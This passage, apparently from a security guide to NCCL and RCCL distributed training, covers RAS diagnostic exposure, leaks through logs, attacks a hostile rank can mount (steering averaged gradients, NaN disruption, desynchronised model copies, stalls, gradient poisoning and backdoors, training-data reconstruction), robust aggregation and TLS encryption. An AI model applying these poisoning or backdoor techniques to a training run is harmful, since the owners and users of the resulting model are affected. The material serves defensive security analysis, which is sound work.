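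The verifier doesn't check whether a policy's decisions are sensible. A policy that restricted NCCL to a single channel passed and reduced throughput by 87% to 95%. NCCLbpf doesn't protect against side channels, resource exhaustion, or bugs in the verifier, the translator and the roughly 2,500 lines of ordinary code that connect them to NCCL. The NCCLbpf paper assumes that the platform's operator writes the policies and doesn't present the system as a way to run code from untrusted customers.

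NCCLbpf also doesn't cover every type of NCCL plugin. It doesn't yet support environment plugins, and its networking support is only a prototype that counts bytes and connections on top of NCCL's own socket code. NCCLbpf loads as a plugin, and NCCL will still load other, unverified plugins beside it. An attacker who can write to a directory on the search path can therefore bypass NCCLbpf. It best suits an operator who already controls which files NCCL loads and wants fewer crashes from their own code.

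### The RAS diagnostic service

When one rank stops responding, all the others wait, and a user who looks at only one machine may not be able to tell which rank is at fault. NVIDIA's *RAS* describes a service, added in NCCL 2.24, for diagnosing this problem. The service, also called RAS (reliability, availability and serviceability), is on by default. Every process in a job runs a RAS thread, and the threads connect to one another over TCP, using the same network interface as bootstrap. Each thread also accepts user queries on port 28028 of localhost, the address a machine uses to connect to itself.

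A user can query it with a small program, ncclras, or by typing commands into a general network tool. NVIDIA describes no password for these commands. One query to one machine returns information about the whole job:

- the number of machines, processes and GPUs
- the address of each machine, with process numbers and the GPUs they use
- the size and state of each communicator
- how many collective operations each rank has started, by type since version 2.26
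- the versions of NCCL, the GPU runtime and the driver, in the JSON format available since 2.28.7.

The ordinary text output lists individual ranks only when something looks unusual, while the JSON output lists them all. Neither contains gradients or parameters, but the output shows how a job is progressing. If the operation count rises from 6,650 to 7,250 in a minute, the job is starting ten operations a second.

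Listening only on localhost blocks connections from other machines but not from other users of the same machine, because Linux lets every local account connect to a localhost port. On a shared server, any user can normally query a colleague's job, including the parts that run on other machines. Containers prevent this if each has its own network, and therefore its own localhost, but not if they share the host's network.

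Users can query the wrong job by accident. Suppose Alice's job is already using port 28028 when Bob starts a job on the same server. Linux doesn't let different users share the port, so Bob's job can't open it. If Bob then runs ncclras with the default address, he gets a report on Alice's job and may look for a fault in the wrong job. Two jobs of the same user can share the port, and then either one may answer. AMD's *RAS*, which documents the equivalent service in RCCL, recommends giving every job its own port through the variable NCCL_RAS_ADDR. That avoids mix-ups but doesn't keep other users out, because they can try other ports.

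The same variable can make the service listen on an external address, for example so that a monitoring system on the cluster's main server can query it. NVIDIA and AMD both warn that this "has security implications that should be considered", but don't list them. The main one is that anyone who can reach the port over the network can use the service.

The warning has become more important since NVIDIA first wrote it. RAS originally only reported on a job, but version 2.31 added commands that change a running one. The first sets which events the profiler plugin receives, on every rank at once. An outsider could use it to disable an operator's monitoring, or to turn on every event and slow the job down. In the example above, Bob could turn off Alice's profiling by mistake. The command has no effect without a profiler plugin and doesn't alter training results, so the damage is limited for now.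 But an operator who opened the port when the service was read-only will also expose any commands NVIDIA adds later.

The diagnostics that compare NCCL variables across ranks, also new in version 2.31, don't run at startup by default, but anyone who can reach the RAS port can request them at any time. If a variable differs between ranks, the report lists each value and the ranks that use it. These values can include file paths and interface names, and presumably NCCL_SOCKET_MAGIC if it differs between ranks. The diagnostics also search each host's kernel log for GPU errors and report only those logged since the RAS thread started or since the previous scan.

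NCCL_RAS_ADDR affects only the port for queries. The connections between RAS threads cross the bootstrap network, unencrypted in a default build, so leaving the variable at localhost doesn't protect them. If RAS can't reach a process for 60 seconds, it declares the process dead and never tries again. A firewall rule that blocks RAS traffic but not RDMA could therefore make RAS report a healthy process as dead. RAS doesn't stop the job, so an operator should check that the process has stopped before killing a long training run.

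Setting NCCL_RAS_ENABLE to 0 turns the diagnostic service off. The service is worth keeping on a machine used by only one customer, because hangs are common and other users can't connect. On shared machines, giving each job's containers a separate network protects the query port and keeps the service available to the user.

### What logs and topology dumps reveal

NCCL's logs contain much of the information that RAS reports, and people copy them more freely. At the INFO level, NCCL logs its settings and bootstrap steps to the program's standard output, which a scheduler usually saves in a file. Anyone who can read that file may learn the job's addresses, network interfaces and configuration.

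Users often post these messages in public when they ask for help. In the IPv6 failure that albertz reported, one error message contains an address and a port number, and the surrounding lines show the layout of a university cluster's file system. The harm is small because the address is link-local and the port was temporary. Internal hostnames, addresses and file paths are more useful to someone who already has an account on the cluster. Users can replace them before posting without making most errors harder to diagnose.

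More detailed logging can also expose a model's approximate size. At the TRACE level, NCCL records every call in enough detail to replay it. In the toy job from the start, an all-reduce of four numbers would show that the model has four parameters. Frameworks divide a real model's gradients among many operations, but someone could still estimate its size by adding up the counts for one training step. NVIDIA's inspector plugin can send similar information to a live dashboard. According to NVIDIA, it labels each measurement with the Slurm job number, machine, GPU, communicator name, number of ranks and message size. A company that keeps its model's size secret should restrict access to the dashboard.

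The variable NCCL_DEBUG_FILE sends the log to a file and overwrites any existing file of that name, so a mistaken path could destroy a saved model. If an administrator sets one fixed path in /etc/nccl.conf, jobs will overwrite each other's logs, or fail to write them when the file belongs to another user. NVIDIA lets the file name include the machine name and process number, which avoids most collisions.

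The variable NCCL_TOPO_DUMP_FILE makes NCCL save its map of the hardware to a file. The map covers the whole NVLink domain, so a user who attaches the file to a bug report may publish the layout of an entire rack, including machines that other people use.

Too little logging makes unfamiliar connections harder to notice. Version 2.32 added a level called ATTN, which prints warnings and some important notices. Older versions don't recognise it, so if an administrator sets NCCL_DEBUG to ATTN for a whole cluster, jobs with older copies of the library will log nothing. AMD recommends setting NCCL_DEBUG to WARN and adding ATTN through a separate variable, NCCL_DEBUG_LEVELS, which older versions ignore.

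## What a hostile rank can do to a job

A hostile rank can get inside the communicator through compromised code or by taking a missing rank's place during bootstrap. The other ranks then add whatever it sends to their own gradients and wait for it whenever it is slow.

### Choosing the average

Suppose ranks 0 to 3 hold the gradients 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one parameter. An all-reduce adds them and each rank divides by four, so the mean is 2.5. If rank 3 sends −26 instead of 4, the sum is −20 and the mean is −5. Training then moves the parameter in the wrong direction, twice as far as it would have moved in the right one.

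With n ranks, the hostile one can reach any target mean T by sending

x = nT − S,

where S is the sum of the other ranks' values. Here x = 4 × (−5) − 6 = −26. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for whole arrays and for any weighted sum in which every rank's weight is non-zero. "Byzantine" is the usual term for a participant that may behave in any way at all.

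To hit the target exactly, the rank must know S, but not the individual values that add up to it. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything. In practice, S can be hard to learn. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) left two coordinated attacks out of a test on 16 machines because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step. But a rough guess of S is often good enough, because averaging divides the error by n. If rank 3 takes S to be 7 instead of 6, it sends −27 and the mean is −5.25.

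In a larger job, a hostile rank has to send a more extreme value to shift the mean by the same amount. With 1,000 ranks and an honest mean of 2.5, one rank would have to send about −7,500 to bring the mean to −5. To disrupt the job without steering the result, the rank can send NaN ("not a number"), because any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. Some training programs skip a step when this happens, so a job that received NaN at every step would keep running without training the model.

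None of this requires a modified copy of NCCL. The hostile process simply passes a false array to the ordinary all-reduce function.

### What each rank receives in a ring

For part of the array, a hostile rank receives S and doesn't have to guess it. In the toy job from the start, the running total for parameter 1 is 9 when it reaches rank 3. That 9 is S, so rank 3 can set the final total to any number.

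The table shows what rank 3 can learn and change if parameters 2, 3 and 4 start at ranks 1, 2 and 3.

| Parameter | Rank 3 first receives | Rank 3 can work out from the final total | Ranks to which it can pass a false total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, the sum from ranks 0, 1 and 2 | Nothing more | 0, 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1, the sum from ranks 1 and 2 | 2, rank 0's own value | None |
| 3 | 2, rank 2's own value | 1, the sum from ranks 0 and 1 | 0 |
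| 4 | Nothing | 6, the sum from ranks 0, 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

For example, the final total for parameter 2 is 7. Rank 3 subtracts the 1 it received and its own 4, which leaves 2, rank 0's value.

Each column of the toy job stands for a segment of a long array in a real model. An attacker who controls the process of one rank in a ring of n can therefore set the exact result for one nth of the array and learn one nth of each neighbour's gradient. This requires a modified library or a way to read NCCL's buffers, but both are easy for such an attacker.

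NCCL can also use a tree instead of a ring. A rank at the end of a branch then sends its values to its parent before anything else has been added to them. If switches do the additions, no rank receives partial sums, but every rank still gets the total and can subtract its own contribution to find the sum of the others' values. By then it is too late to change that step.

### Copies that no longer match

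In the second half of a ring all-reduce, as Hu and colleagues describe it, each rank copies a finished segment into its output and forwards it unchanged. The algorithm has no step that checks whether the segment is unchanged.

For parameter 4 in the table, rank 2 finishes the total, 8, and sends it to rank 3. If rank 3 forwards 80 instead, ranks 0 and 1 store 80 while rank 2 keeps 8. Their copies of the model now differ, and at the next training step each rank computes a gradient for its own copy. The all-reduce adds these gradients as if they belonged to one model. This follows from the order of the steps in the all-reduce and isn't a demonstrated attack.

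AMD defines an all-reduce as giving identical results to every rank, but the operation itself doesn't check that the results match. An application could compare checksums of the model copies from time to time, which would also catch hardware faults. The checksums must travel by a route where a hostile rank can't alter them, because an all-gather around the same ring as the all-reduce would pass some of them through that rank.

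Training schemes that divide the parameters among ranks give a hostile rank more direct control. Each rank updates its own part of the model, and an all-gather distributes the updated parts. A hostile rank can ignore the gradients and send false parameters. With four ranks, it would control a quarter of the model.

### Stalling the group

If rank 3 stops during a ring all-reduce, rank 0 waits for rank 3, rank 1 waits for rank 0, and soon the whole job is idle. A rank can have much the same effect by calling a different operation from the others or passing a different array size.

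The link faults that Zhang and colleagues recorded can accidentally cause the same kind of stall, which lasts until a timeout ends the job.

An application can set its own timeout. In NVIDIA's *building scalable and fault tolerant nccl applications*, the sample code repeatedly checks whether an NCCL operation is still in progress and is meant to give up after ten seconds. But the printed code has the comparison reversed and raises the timeout if less than ten seconds have passed. A programmer who copied it would see operations fail almost at once.

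Even a correct timeout doesn't stop a rank that delays each call by less than the limit. If an iteration makes 300 calls one after another and a hostile rank delays each by nine seconds, the iteration takes an extra 45 minutes, though no call reaches a ten-second limit. An operator therefore also needs to monitor the time per iteration.

After a timeout, the application can recover in several ways. The function ncclCommAbort cancels the current operations and ends the communicator. According to NVIDIA's *Communicator Creation and Management Functions*, ncclCommRevoke cancels the operations without destroying the communicator's resources. The function ncclCommShrink builds a new communicator without the ranks that the application lists. An example in AMD's *Fault tolerance in RCCL* drops one failed rank this way and renumbers the remaining ranks from 0.

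The example assumes that the application knows which rank failed. A stall doesn't show which rank caused it, because every rank is waiting. The RAS service's operation counts can help after an ordinary fault, but a hostile process could report false counts for itself. Removing the rank doesn't undo its earlier contributions, so the operator should go back to a model saved before the rank turned hostile, if they know when that happened.

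### Poisoned gradients in experiments

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested false gradients in a ring of 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. They trained small networks to recognise ten classes of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and ten of everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The malicious participants changed their gradients but otherwise followed the all-reduce correctly.

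| Attack on plain ring all-reduce | Error on Fashion-MNIST | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 24% |
| Gradients from wrongly labelled data | 19% | 31% |
| Random gradients | 27% | 89% |
| Backdoor | 20% | 47% |

Guessing would give an error of 90%, so random gradients destroyed the CIFAR-10 model. The backdoor on Fashion-MNIST is more worrying because an operator who checked only accuracy would probably miss it. A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a certain trigger. This one worked 94% of the time but raised the error on ordinary inputs by only one percentage point.

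The experiments used small image models, and a fifth of the participants were hostile. The results are good evidence that a plain sum offers no protection, but they are little help in estimating how much one hostile rank among thousands could achieve against a large language model without sending conspicuously large gradients.

### Recovering the training data

A hostile rank can also try to reconstruct the data that produced the other ranks' gradients. This matters most when several organisations train together on private data. In a job run by one company, every rank can often read the whole dataset anyway.

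In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) started with random data, computed the gradient it would produce, and adjusted the data until that gradient matched the real one. From small batches, they recovered images almost pixel for pixel and sentences almost word for word. They warned that any participant in a ring all-reduce could steal its neighbours' data. This is true in a job with two ranks, where either rank can subtract its own gradient from the total to get the other's. The warning is too strong for a large ring of n ranks, where a rank obtains only one nth of each neighbour's gradient separately from other ranks' gradients.

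Newer attacks can separate examples whose gradients have already been added together. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructed film reviews from the gradients of GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion parameters. The reconstructions were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original word sequence a reconstruction contains and gives 100 for a perfect match. With 16 reviews in a batch, SOMP scored 76.4, while an earlier method, DAGER, scored 31.6. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

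The attacker in *SOMP* was a central server that received one participant's gradient, but a rank can get something similar by subtracting its own gradient from the combined one. This puts a small collaboration at more risk than a large training run. With four ranks and four reviews on each, rank 3 could isolate the combined gradient of the other 12 reviews, well within the range that Li and Li tested. With 64 ranks and eight reviews on each, the remaining gradient would combine 504 reviews, about four times their largest batch.

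Adding noise to the gradients can block an attack, but it can also make the model much less accurate, and noise that stops one attack may not stop another. Zhu and colleagues stopped their own attack with Gaussian noise, but the amount needed cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. DAGER recovered almost nothing from noisy gradients, whereas *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacked Google's language model Gemma-3-4B at a noise level of 0.001 and still scored more than 70% on ROUGE-1, a measure of matching words.

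Encryption can hide the partial sums from the ranks themselves. *MYSTIKO* (2020) describes a ring all-reduce that uses Paillier encryption, which lets a rank add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each rank still learns the final total, so it can subtract its own gradients to get the sum of the others'. Gragera Garcés and Pira (2026), in *Quantum ring all-reduce*, hide individual contributions with entangled particles, but a cluster would need quantum links between its machines.

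### Why the median doesn't fit

A median would limit the damage in the first example. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, and if the 4 becomes −26, the median falls only to 1.5.

An ordinary all-reduce works because a rank can add its value to a running total and discard the earlier values. Ranks can't compute a median this way because once one rank has combined 1 and 2 into 1.5, the next rank can't recover the two numbers, which it needs to find the median of a longer list.

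Each rank could collect all the gradients and compute the median itself, but this takes far more traffic. Suppose a gradient has a billion two-byte numbers, or 2 GB, and the job has 64 ranks. Each rank receives about 3.9 GB in a ring all-reduce. To collect the other 63 gradients, it would have to receive 126 GB, or 32 times as much.

The ranks can avoid most of that traffic by dividing the work. Rank 0 collects the first segment of the gradient from every rank, rank 1 collects the second, and so on. Each rank takes the median across the copies of its segment and sends the result to the others. This moves no more data than a ring, but a single rank determines the result for each segment, and each rank can read a segment of every other rank's gradient.

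Robust rules have weaknesses too. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours. It needs at least five ranks to tolerate one hostile rank, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of ranks. In Fang and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, an attack designed against Krum raised its error from 21% to 90% and the median's error from 23% to 42%.

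### What robust and verifiable collectives cost

Fang and colleagues' own method, BRACE, keeps the ring but sends only the sign of each number. In the first example, −26 counts as one vote for "minus", and the three honest ranks outvote it. BRACE kept the error on CIFAR-10 between 24% and 26% under every attack they tried. On Fashion-MNIST, it withstood one attack with up to 40% of participants malicious but failed at 45%. With 32-bit gradients, it also needs only about half the traffic of an ordinary ring. However, the ranks lose the size of each gradient value, which many training methods use.

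BRACE also relies on every rank to count and forward the votes honestly. If a programmer built it on NCCL's ordinary sum, a hostile rank could still add −26 to the count instead of −1. The rank that finishes a segment could announce any result. Fang and colleagues leave this problem to a separate system that checks whether participants follow the protocol.

Gorbunov and colleagues check both the gradients and the additions:

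1. Each rank divides its gradient into segments and publishes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each one. Digital signatures prevent other ranks from forging these messages.
2. One rank collects each segment from everyone, combines the values under a rule that limits the pull of outliers, and publishes a hash of the result. A rank that sent different results to different peers would fail this check.
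3. The ranks jointly draw a random number and use it to test the combined results without exchanging the full gradients again.
4. Randomly chosen validators recompute other ranks' gradients from the same data. If a validator reports a false gradient, every rank repeats the calculation, and the group bans whichever side lied.

With 7 of 16 ranks malicious, an image classifier recovered from every attack in the tests. The ranks usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps. This required two validators, which used one eighth of the group's computing power. The extra traffic grows with the square of the number of ranks but not with the size of the model, so it is small when a large model trains on a moderate number of ranks.

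The method requires every rank to have access to all the training data, so hospitals that want to keep their records private can't use it. A recomputed gradient must also match the original exactly, because one different bit changes the hash. An exact match could be difficult to get if the ranks use different kinds of GPU.

Another approach is to give the same data to several ranks and compare their results. In the simplest version, three ranks compute each gradient so that two honest ranks can outvote a hostile one, but the job then does only a third as much useful work. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) develops this approach further.

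These defences protect sums, but large models are often also split into stages, with each stage's layers held by different ranks. A rank at one stage sends its output directly to the next, and a false output affects every later layer. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifier machines between stages. A verifier keeps a running average of what the ranks at one stage send and flags large deviations. When a quarter of the ranks at each stage were malicious, the system generally identified them with F1 scores above 90%, and it detected the most damaging attacks most reliably.

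*SENTINEL* avoids repeating the computation, but all traffic between stages must pass through the verifiers. On a fast cluster, that would give up the direct GPU transfers that NCCL is designed to provide. The running average comes from a warm-up period in which every rank is honest, so the method offers less protection against a rank that was hostile from the start.

Neither NCCL nor RCCL includes a median or a verified all-reduce, so an operator would have to build one on top of the library or replace part of it. A company that controls all its machines would find it hard to justify giving up an eighth of its GPUs, and will usually do better to keep hostile ranks out and save the model often. A group of volunteers training on public data can't vet every member, so giving up an eighth may be reasonable for them.

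## Encrypting and authenticating the connections

The magic value can't keep out someone who reads it off the network. NVIDIA's documentation from autumn 2026 describes a stronger option, in which NCCL protects its own TCP connections with TLS and a pre-shared key (PSK).

### Turning on TLS in NCCL

A default build of NCCL doesn't include TLS. According to NVIDIA, whoever compiles the library has to select it with `TLS_BACKEND=OPENSSL3`, and the build fails if it can't find the OpenSSL 3 encryption library. NCCL also loads OpenSSL when a job starts, so a team that compiles NCCL in one container image and runs jobs in a smaller one needs OpenSSL in both.

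Even with TLS compiled into the library, every process must turn it on by calling ncclSetEncryption with the same PSK before it creates a unique ID or starts any other NCCL networking. All communicators in a process share this key, which must stay the same until the job ends.

NVIDIA lists no environment variable for encryption in version 2.32. An administrator therefore can't switch it on for a whole cluster in /etc/nccl.conf, and each program or framework has to enable it in its own code. A line in that file can't switch encryption off either, but it can move data to a transport that TLS doesn't cover.

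If a program requests encryption with ncclSetEncryption and NCCL can't provide it, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing unencrypted. This happens when the build lacks TLS, OpenSSL is missing or the key is invalid. Returning an error is safer than how NCCL handles NCCL_SOCKET_MAGIC, where a typo makes it revert to the built-in constant. But a program that never calls ncclSetEncryption communicates unencrypted without an error, even if the build supports TLS.

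### What happens when two ranks connect

NCCL uses the PSK to authenticate a TLS 1.3 handshake on each connection and to derive new traffic keys for it. Under the TLS 1.3 standard and OpenSSL's default settings, a connection from rank 1 to rank 2 would start like this:

1. Rank 1 sends a random number, its half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange (a way to agree on a secret in public) and a code computed from the message and the PSK.
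2. Rank 2 computes the same code with its own copy of the PSK and refuses the connection if the two differ.
3. Rank 2 replies with its own random number, its half of the exchange and a code that proves it has the PSK too.
4. Both ranks derive the traffic keys from the PSK and the exchange, and encrypt everything that follows.

NVIDIA doesn't specify whether NCCL keeps the Diffie–Hellman exchange, which TLS 1.3 allows a program to leave out. The exchange prevents somebody who records a job's traffic and later steals the PSK from decrypting the recording.

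The handshake also limits what an outsider can do through an open TCPStore. Someone who reads the unique ID there learns the root listener's address but can't complete a handshake with it. Replacing the ID can send the ranks to the wrong address, but the handshake there fails, so the job stops instead of adding false gradients. A process left over from an earlier run also fails the handshake, provided each run gets a new key.

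However, TLS doesn't check that a unique ID is the right one. Suppose a job has two communicators of four ranks each, and an outsider swaps their IDs in the store before ranks 1 to 3 of each group have read them. Those ranks would join the other group's rank 0. Every handshake would succeed because all eight processes have the same key, and the job could sum the wrong gradients.

### Choosing and delivering the key

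The key must be a null-terminated string of at least 32 bytes, according to NVIDIA's *Types*, but a key that long can still be easy to guess. For example, padding a Slurm job number with zeros makes it long enough but no harder to guess. An attacker who has recorded one handshake can test guesses against the code in step 1 without contacting the job.

A random key can also go wrong, because a null-terminated string ends at its first zero byte. If a program fills the key with 32 random bytes, the chance that at least one of them is zero is

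1 − (255/256)³² ≈ 11.8%.

NCCL would then read a key that is too short, and about one job in eight would presumably fail to start. Writing the 32 random bytes as 64 hexadecimal characters avoids this and keeps all 256 bits of randomness.

NVIDIA makes the application responsible for getting the key to every process. Its sample code uses a variable called jobPsk but doesn't show where the value comes from. TCPStore is a poor way to distribute the key, because anyone who can reach the store could read the key along with the unique ID. A command-line argument is no better, because on many Linux systems every user can see the arguments of every process.

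An environment variable is normally hidden from other ordinary users, but a key stored in one could leak if the variable is named like an NCCL setting. For example, if the key were in NCCL_JOB_KEY and one machine had an old copy, NVIDIA's RAS diagnostics could list both keys in their report on mismatched NCCL variables. A file that only the job's user can read is safer, as is the secret store that many schedulers provide.

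### The first version with TLS, and RCCL

NCCL most likely added TLS in version 2.32. The documentation for that version has sections on building with TLS and configuring encryption. The release notes for 2.31.2 don't mention TLS, though they list changes as small as fixes for single memory leaks. This evidence is indirect, because NVIDIA doesn't say which version introduced TLS, as it does for many settings. A program written for TLS won't accidentally run unencrypted on an older library, because ncclSetEncryption doesn't exist there and the program would fail to build or load.

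In AMD's documentation for RCCL, a November 2026 copy of *Types* describes the same encryption mode and 32-byte minimum. In August, AMD's function list, adapted from NVIDIA's, didn't include ncclSetEncryption, and AMD's *API library* listed no encryption constants. AMD therefore seems to have documented the option between August and November, which fits its statement that RCCL 2.32.3 is compatible with NCCL 2.32.3.

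The encryption entry repeats NVIDIA's wording, so AMD could have copied it before the feature worked. But AMD edited the page for RCCL, such as by changing one setting's default, which makes an oversight less likely. An operator can find out whether the feature works by calling the function on the installed version and checking the result.

### What the encryption covers

NCCL's TLS covers traffic that passes through the library's own socket code. The coverage looks like this:

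| Traffic | Encrypted by NCCL's TLS |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap and other coordination over TCP | Yes |
| Data sent by the built-in socket transport | Yes |
| RAS connections between a job's processes | Yes |
| Queries to the RAS port | Not documented |
| Data sent by RDMA | No |
| Data sent over NVLink or another direct GPU path | No |
| Shared host memory | No |
| Plugins with their own transport | No |
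| The launcher, and delivery of the PSK and unique ID | No |

NVIDIA warns that changing the key while RAS connections are active can stop processes from reconnecting, which suggests that these connections use the key. User queries use a separate port, and NVIDIA doesn't mention giving the ncclras client a key, so operators should assume that the port is still open to other local users.

In a job on two servers with eight GPUs each, connected by InfiniBand, TLS lets the ranks authenticate one another during bootstrap and exchange their RDMA addresses privately. The ranks then send every gradient unencrypted over NVLink or InfiniBand. TLS makes it much harder for an outsider to join the job, but someone who can capture the InfiniBand traffic can still copy the model and read the rkeys that grant access to memory.

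An operator can send all data between machines through TLS by choosing NCCL's built-in "Socket" network module, either in the program or by setting `NCCL_NET=Socket`, but this gives up the speed of RDMA. If the job keeps RDMA, `NCCL_OOB_NET_ENABLE` should stay off so that all bootstrap traffic remains on TCP.

### One key for every rank

A successful handshake proves that a process has the job's key but, as with the magic value, not which rank it is.

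If rank 3 of a four-rank job is compromised and rank 2 is slow to start, rank 3 can open a second connection to the root listener and report as rank 2. The handshake succeeds, and rank 3 occupies two of the four places. If it can also redirect traffic between ranks 0 and 1, it can complete a separate handshake with each of them, posing to each as the other, and read or change whatever they exchange over TCP.

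A compromised process gains little by posing as a second rank in an ordinary all-reduce, where one hostile rank can already choose the average. It gains more in a job that uses a robust rule such as Krum, which needs five ranks to tolerate one hostile rank and seven to tolerate two. A process posing as two ranks could therefore defeat a five-rank job designed to tolerate one hostile rank.

Giving each pair of ranks its own key would prevent this, but a job with n ranks would need n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for 1,000 ranks. Certificates scale better because each rank needs only one. The launcher could sign a certificate for each rank that includes the rank's number, and each rank would check its peer's number during the handshake. NCCL's interface accepts only a PSK, so a programmer can't use certificates without changing the library.

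A shared key also makes it hard to expel a rank permanently. After the application drops a compromised rank with ncclCommShrink, that rank still has the key, and the other ranks can't change theirs while the job runs. According to NVIDIA, ncclCommGrow can later add ranks to a running job using a new unique ID. If the expelled process can read that ID from the store, it has what it needs to rejoin. Restarting the job with a new key is safer.

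The shared key is a reasonable compromise for a company that runs the same program on all its machines, because an attacker who controls one rank can often take over others in the same way. It suits a collaboration between several organisations much less well, since the members may want to know which of them sent a particular gradient.

### Gloo in the same job

Many PyTorch jobs use Gloo alongside NCCL. NCCL's TLS doesn't cover Gloo's connections, but Gloo has its own TLS transport. To use it in PyTorch, a user sets GLOO_DEVICE_TRANSPORT to TCP_TLS and gives each process a private key, a certificate and the certificate of the authority that signed it. The two connected processes then check each other's certificates.

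Gloo appears to check only that the right authority signed a certificate, without comparing the certificate with the rank number, though it could in principle use certificates to give every rank its own identity. An operator who copies one certificate to every machine has much the same protection as with a PSK. Separate certificates at least let the operator withdraw one machine's access at the next start without replacing the other machines' certificates.

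Neither library encrypts TCPStore, which also carries Gloo's addresses. A job that uses TLS in both libraries therefore still needs a firewall rule for the store's port.

### Encryption below the library

An operator can also encrypt traffic in the operating system, the network card or the switches, which works with any version of NCCL and needs no change to the training program. These methods authenticate machines or network devices instead of jobs:

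| Method | Where encryption happens | RDMA traffic |
|---|---|---|
| WireGuard | In the operating system, between two machines | Not covered |
| IPsec | In the operating system or network card, between two machines | RoCE, if the card supports it |
| MACsec | On each Ethernet link, between neighbouring devices | RoCE |
| PSP | In the network card, for each connection | Not covered by Linux's TCP version |

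WireGuard, a common tool for private networks, is the easiest option to add to an old installation. It creates a network interface that an administrator can name in NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME to encrypt NCCL's bootstrap traffic. On a cluster with RDMA cards, the gradients still bypass WireGuard.

MACsec decrypts traffic at every switch and encrypts it again for the next link. It protects against someone who taps a cable, but an attacker who controls a switch can read all the traffic passing through it. IPsec keeps the data encrypted from one machine to the other. Neither helps against an attacker with an account on either machine, as the packet injection in *NeVerMore* showed for IPsec. Neither method covers native InfiniBand, which isn't Ethernet and doesn't carry its data in IP packets.

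Google's PSP protocol addresses the shortage of memory on network cards, and the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* explains how Linux supports it. The receiving card stores one device key and uses it with information in the packet to derive the key for each connection, so it doesn't need to store thousands of separate keys. sRDMA saves memory in a similar way. With PSP, the two programs must exchange their keys by some other secure means. NCCL's built-in socket code has no documented support for PSP, so for now an operator would have to add it through a network plugin.

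### NVLink encryption and confidential computing

Network encryption can't protect data that moves between GPUs in the same server. Most operators don't need that protection, because someone who can tap NVLink usually has physical access to the machine. But a customer who rents a server may still want to hide the data from the provider's staff.

In confidential computing, the main processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's administrator can't read it, and the hardware produces signed evidence, called attestation, of which software started. If the virtual machine uses a GPU, the system also has to protect the link between the processor and the GPU. With eight GPUs, the all-reduce also sends gradients between them, so the gradients could leak over NVLink too.

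Support for NVLink encryption differs between NVIDIA's GPU generations. On Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, the Protected PCIe mode doesn't support it at all, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* That mode therefore relies on nobody tampering with the links and switches inside the server. This is acceptable against other customers if one customer has all the GPUs, but it gives weaker protection against an insider with access to the hardware.

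Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink, but the feature took some time to reach users. One participant in the thread found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and someone replied promising support for the B200 GPU in a later release. In a further post, a user confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with version 590 of the driver and full NVLink encryption. This one user's report is good evidence that the feature exists, but it isn't a test of the feature's security.

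NVLink encryption ends at the edge of the NVLink network. A confidential job that spans several machines must also protect its InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic, because the provider usually controls the switches. NCCL's TLS with the socket transport is useful here because it encrypts and decrypts the data inside the customer's virtual machines. Attestation can also be used to deliver the PSK safely. The customer's key server sends the key only to a virtual machine whose evidence matches the approved software, but this doesn't protect the key if the approved software itself contains hostile code.

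### What encryption costs

NVIDIA gives no speed measurements for TLS in its setup instructions. The forum reply about Blackwell puts NVLink encryption at "(near) line speeds", also without a measurement. Simple estimates can still show where encryption is likely to slow communication substantially.

A full TLS 1.3 record normally adds only 22 bytes to the 16,384 bytes of data it carries, or 0.13%. The processor time spent on encryption and decryption matters much more. The table assumes that one processor core can encrypt or decrypt 4 GB/s, a rough figure for a recent server, and that the job sends and receives at full speed at the same time.

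| Network speed per server | Data in each direction | Cores needed for encryption and decryption |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 3.1 GB/s | about 2 |
| 100 Gbit/s | 12.5 GB/s | about 6 |
| 400 Gbit/s | 50 GB/s | 25 |
| 8 × 400 Gbit/s | 400 GB/s | 200 |

On a small cluster with ordinary Ethernet, a server can probably spare two to six cores. A large training server with a 400 Gbit/s card for each GPU would need more cores than many such servers have, and would lose the benefit of RDMA. A single connection may slow down sooner than the table suggests, because one thread at 4 GB/s can fill only 32 Gbit/s. NCCL can use several threads for its socket transport, and an operator who turns on TLS may need to increase the thread count.

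NVLink is faster still. In the NCCLbpf tests, eight B300 GPUs completed an all-reduce of 128 MiB in about 394 microseconds without encryption. If they used a ring, each GPU sent 1.75 times the size of the array, or about 235 MB, at almost 600 GB/s. At 4 GB/s per core, encrypting one GPU's outgoing traffic would take about 150 cores, so NVLink encryption needs dedicated circuits in the GPU.

Handshakes delay the start of a job. NVIDIA's default rate of 7,000 bootstrap messages a second leaves the root listener 143 microseconds for each. If a handshake took 500 microseconds, a single root listener serving 10,000 ranks would need ten seconds for 20,000 handshakes, because each rank connects to the listener and the listener connects back. Several root listeners could share that work. That delay hardly matters in a training run of several weeks, but it could be a nuisance for a service that restarts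 often.

None of these estimates gives the effect on a whole training run, because frameworks often exchange some gradients while the GPUs are still computing others. An operator can measure that effect by timing the same training steps with RDMA, with unencrypted sockets and with encrypted sockets. The unencrypted socket run is needed to separate the slowdown caused by TLS from the slowdown caused by giving up RDMA.
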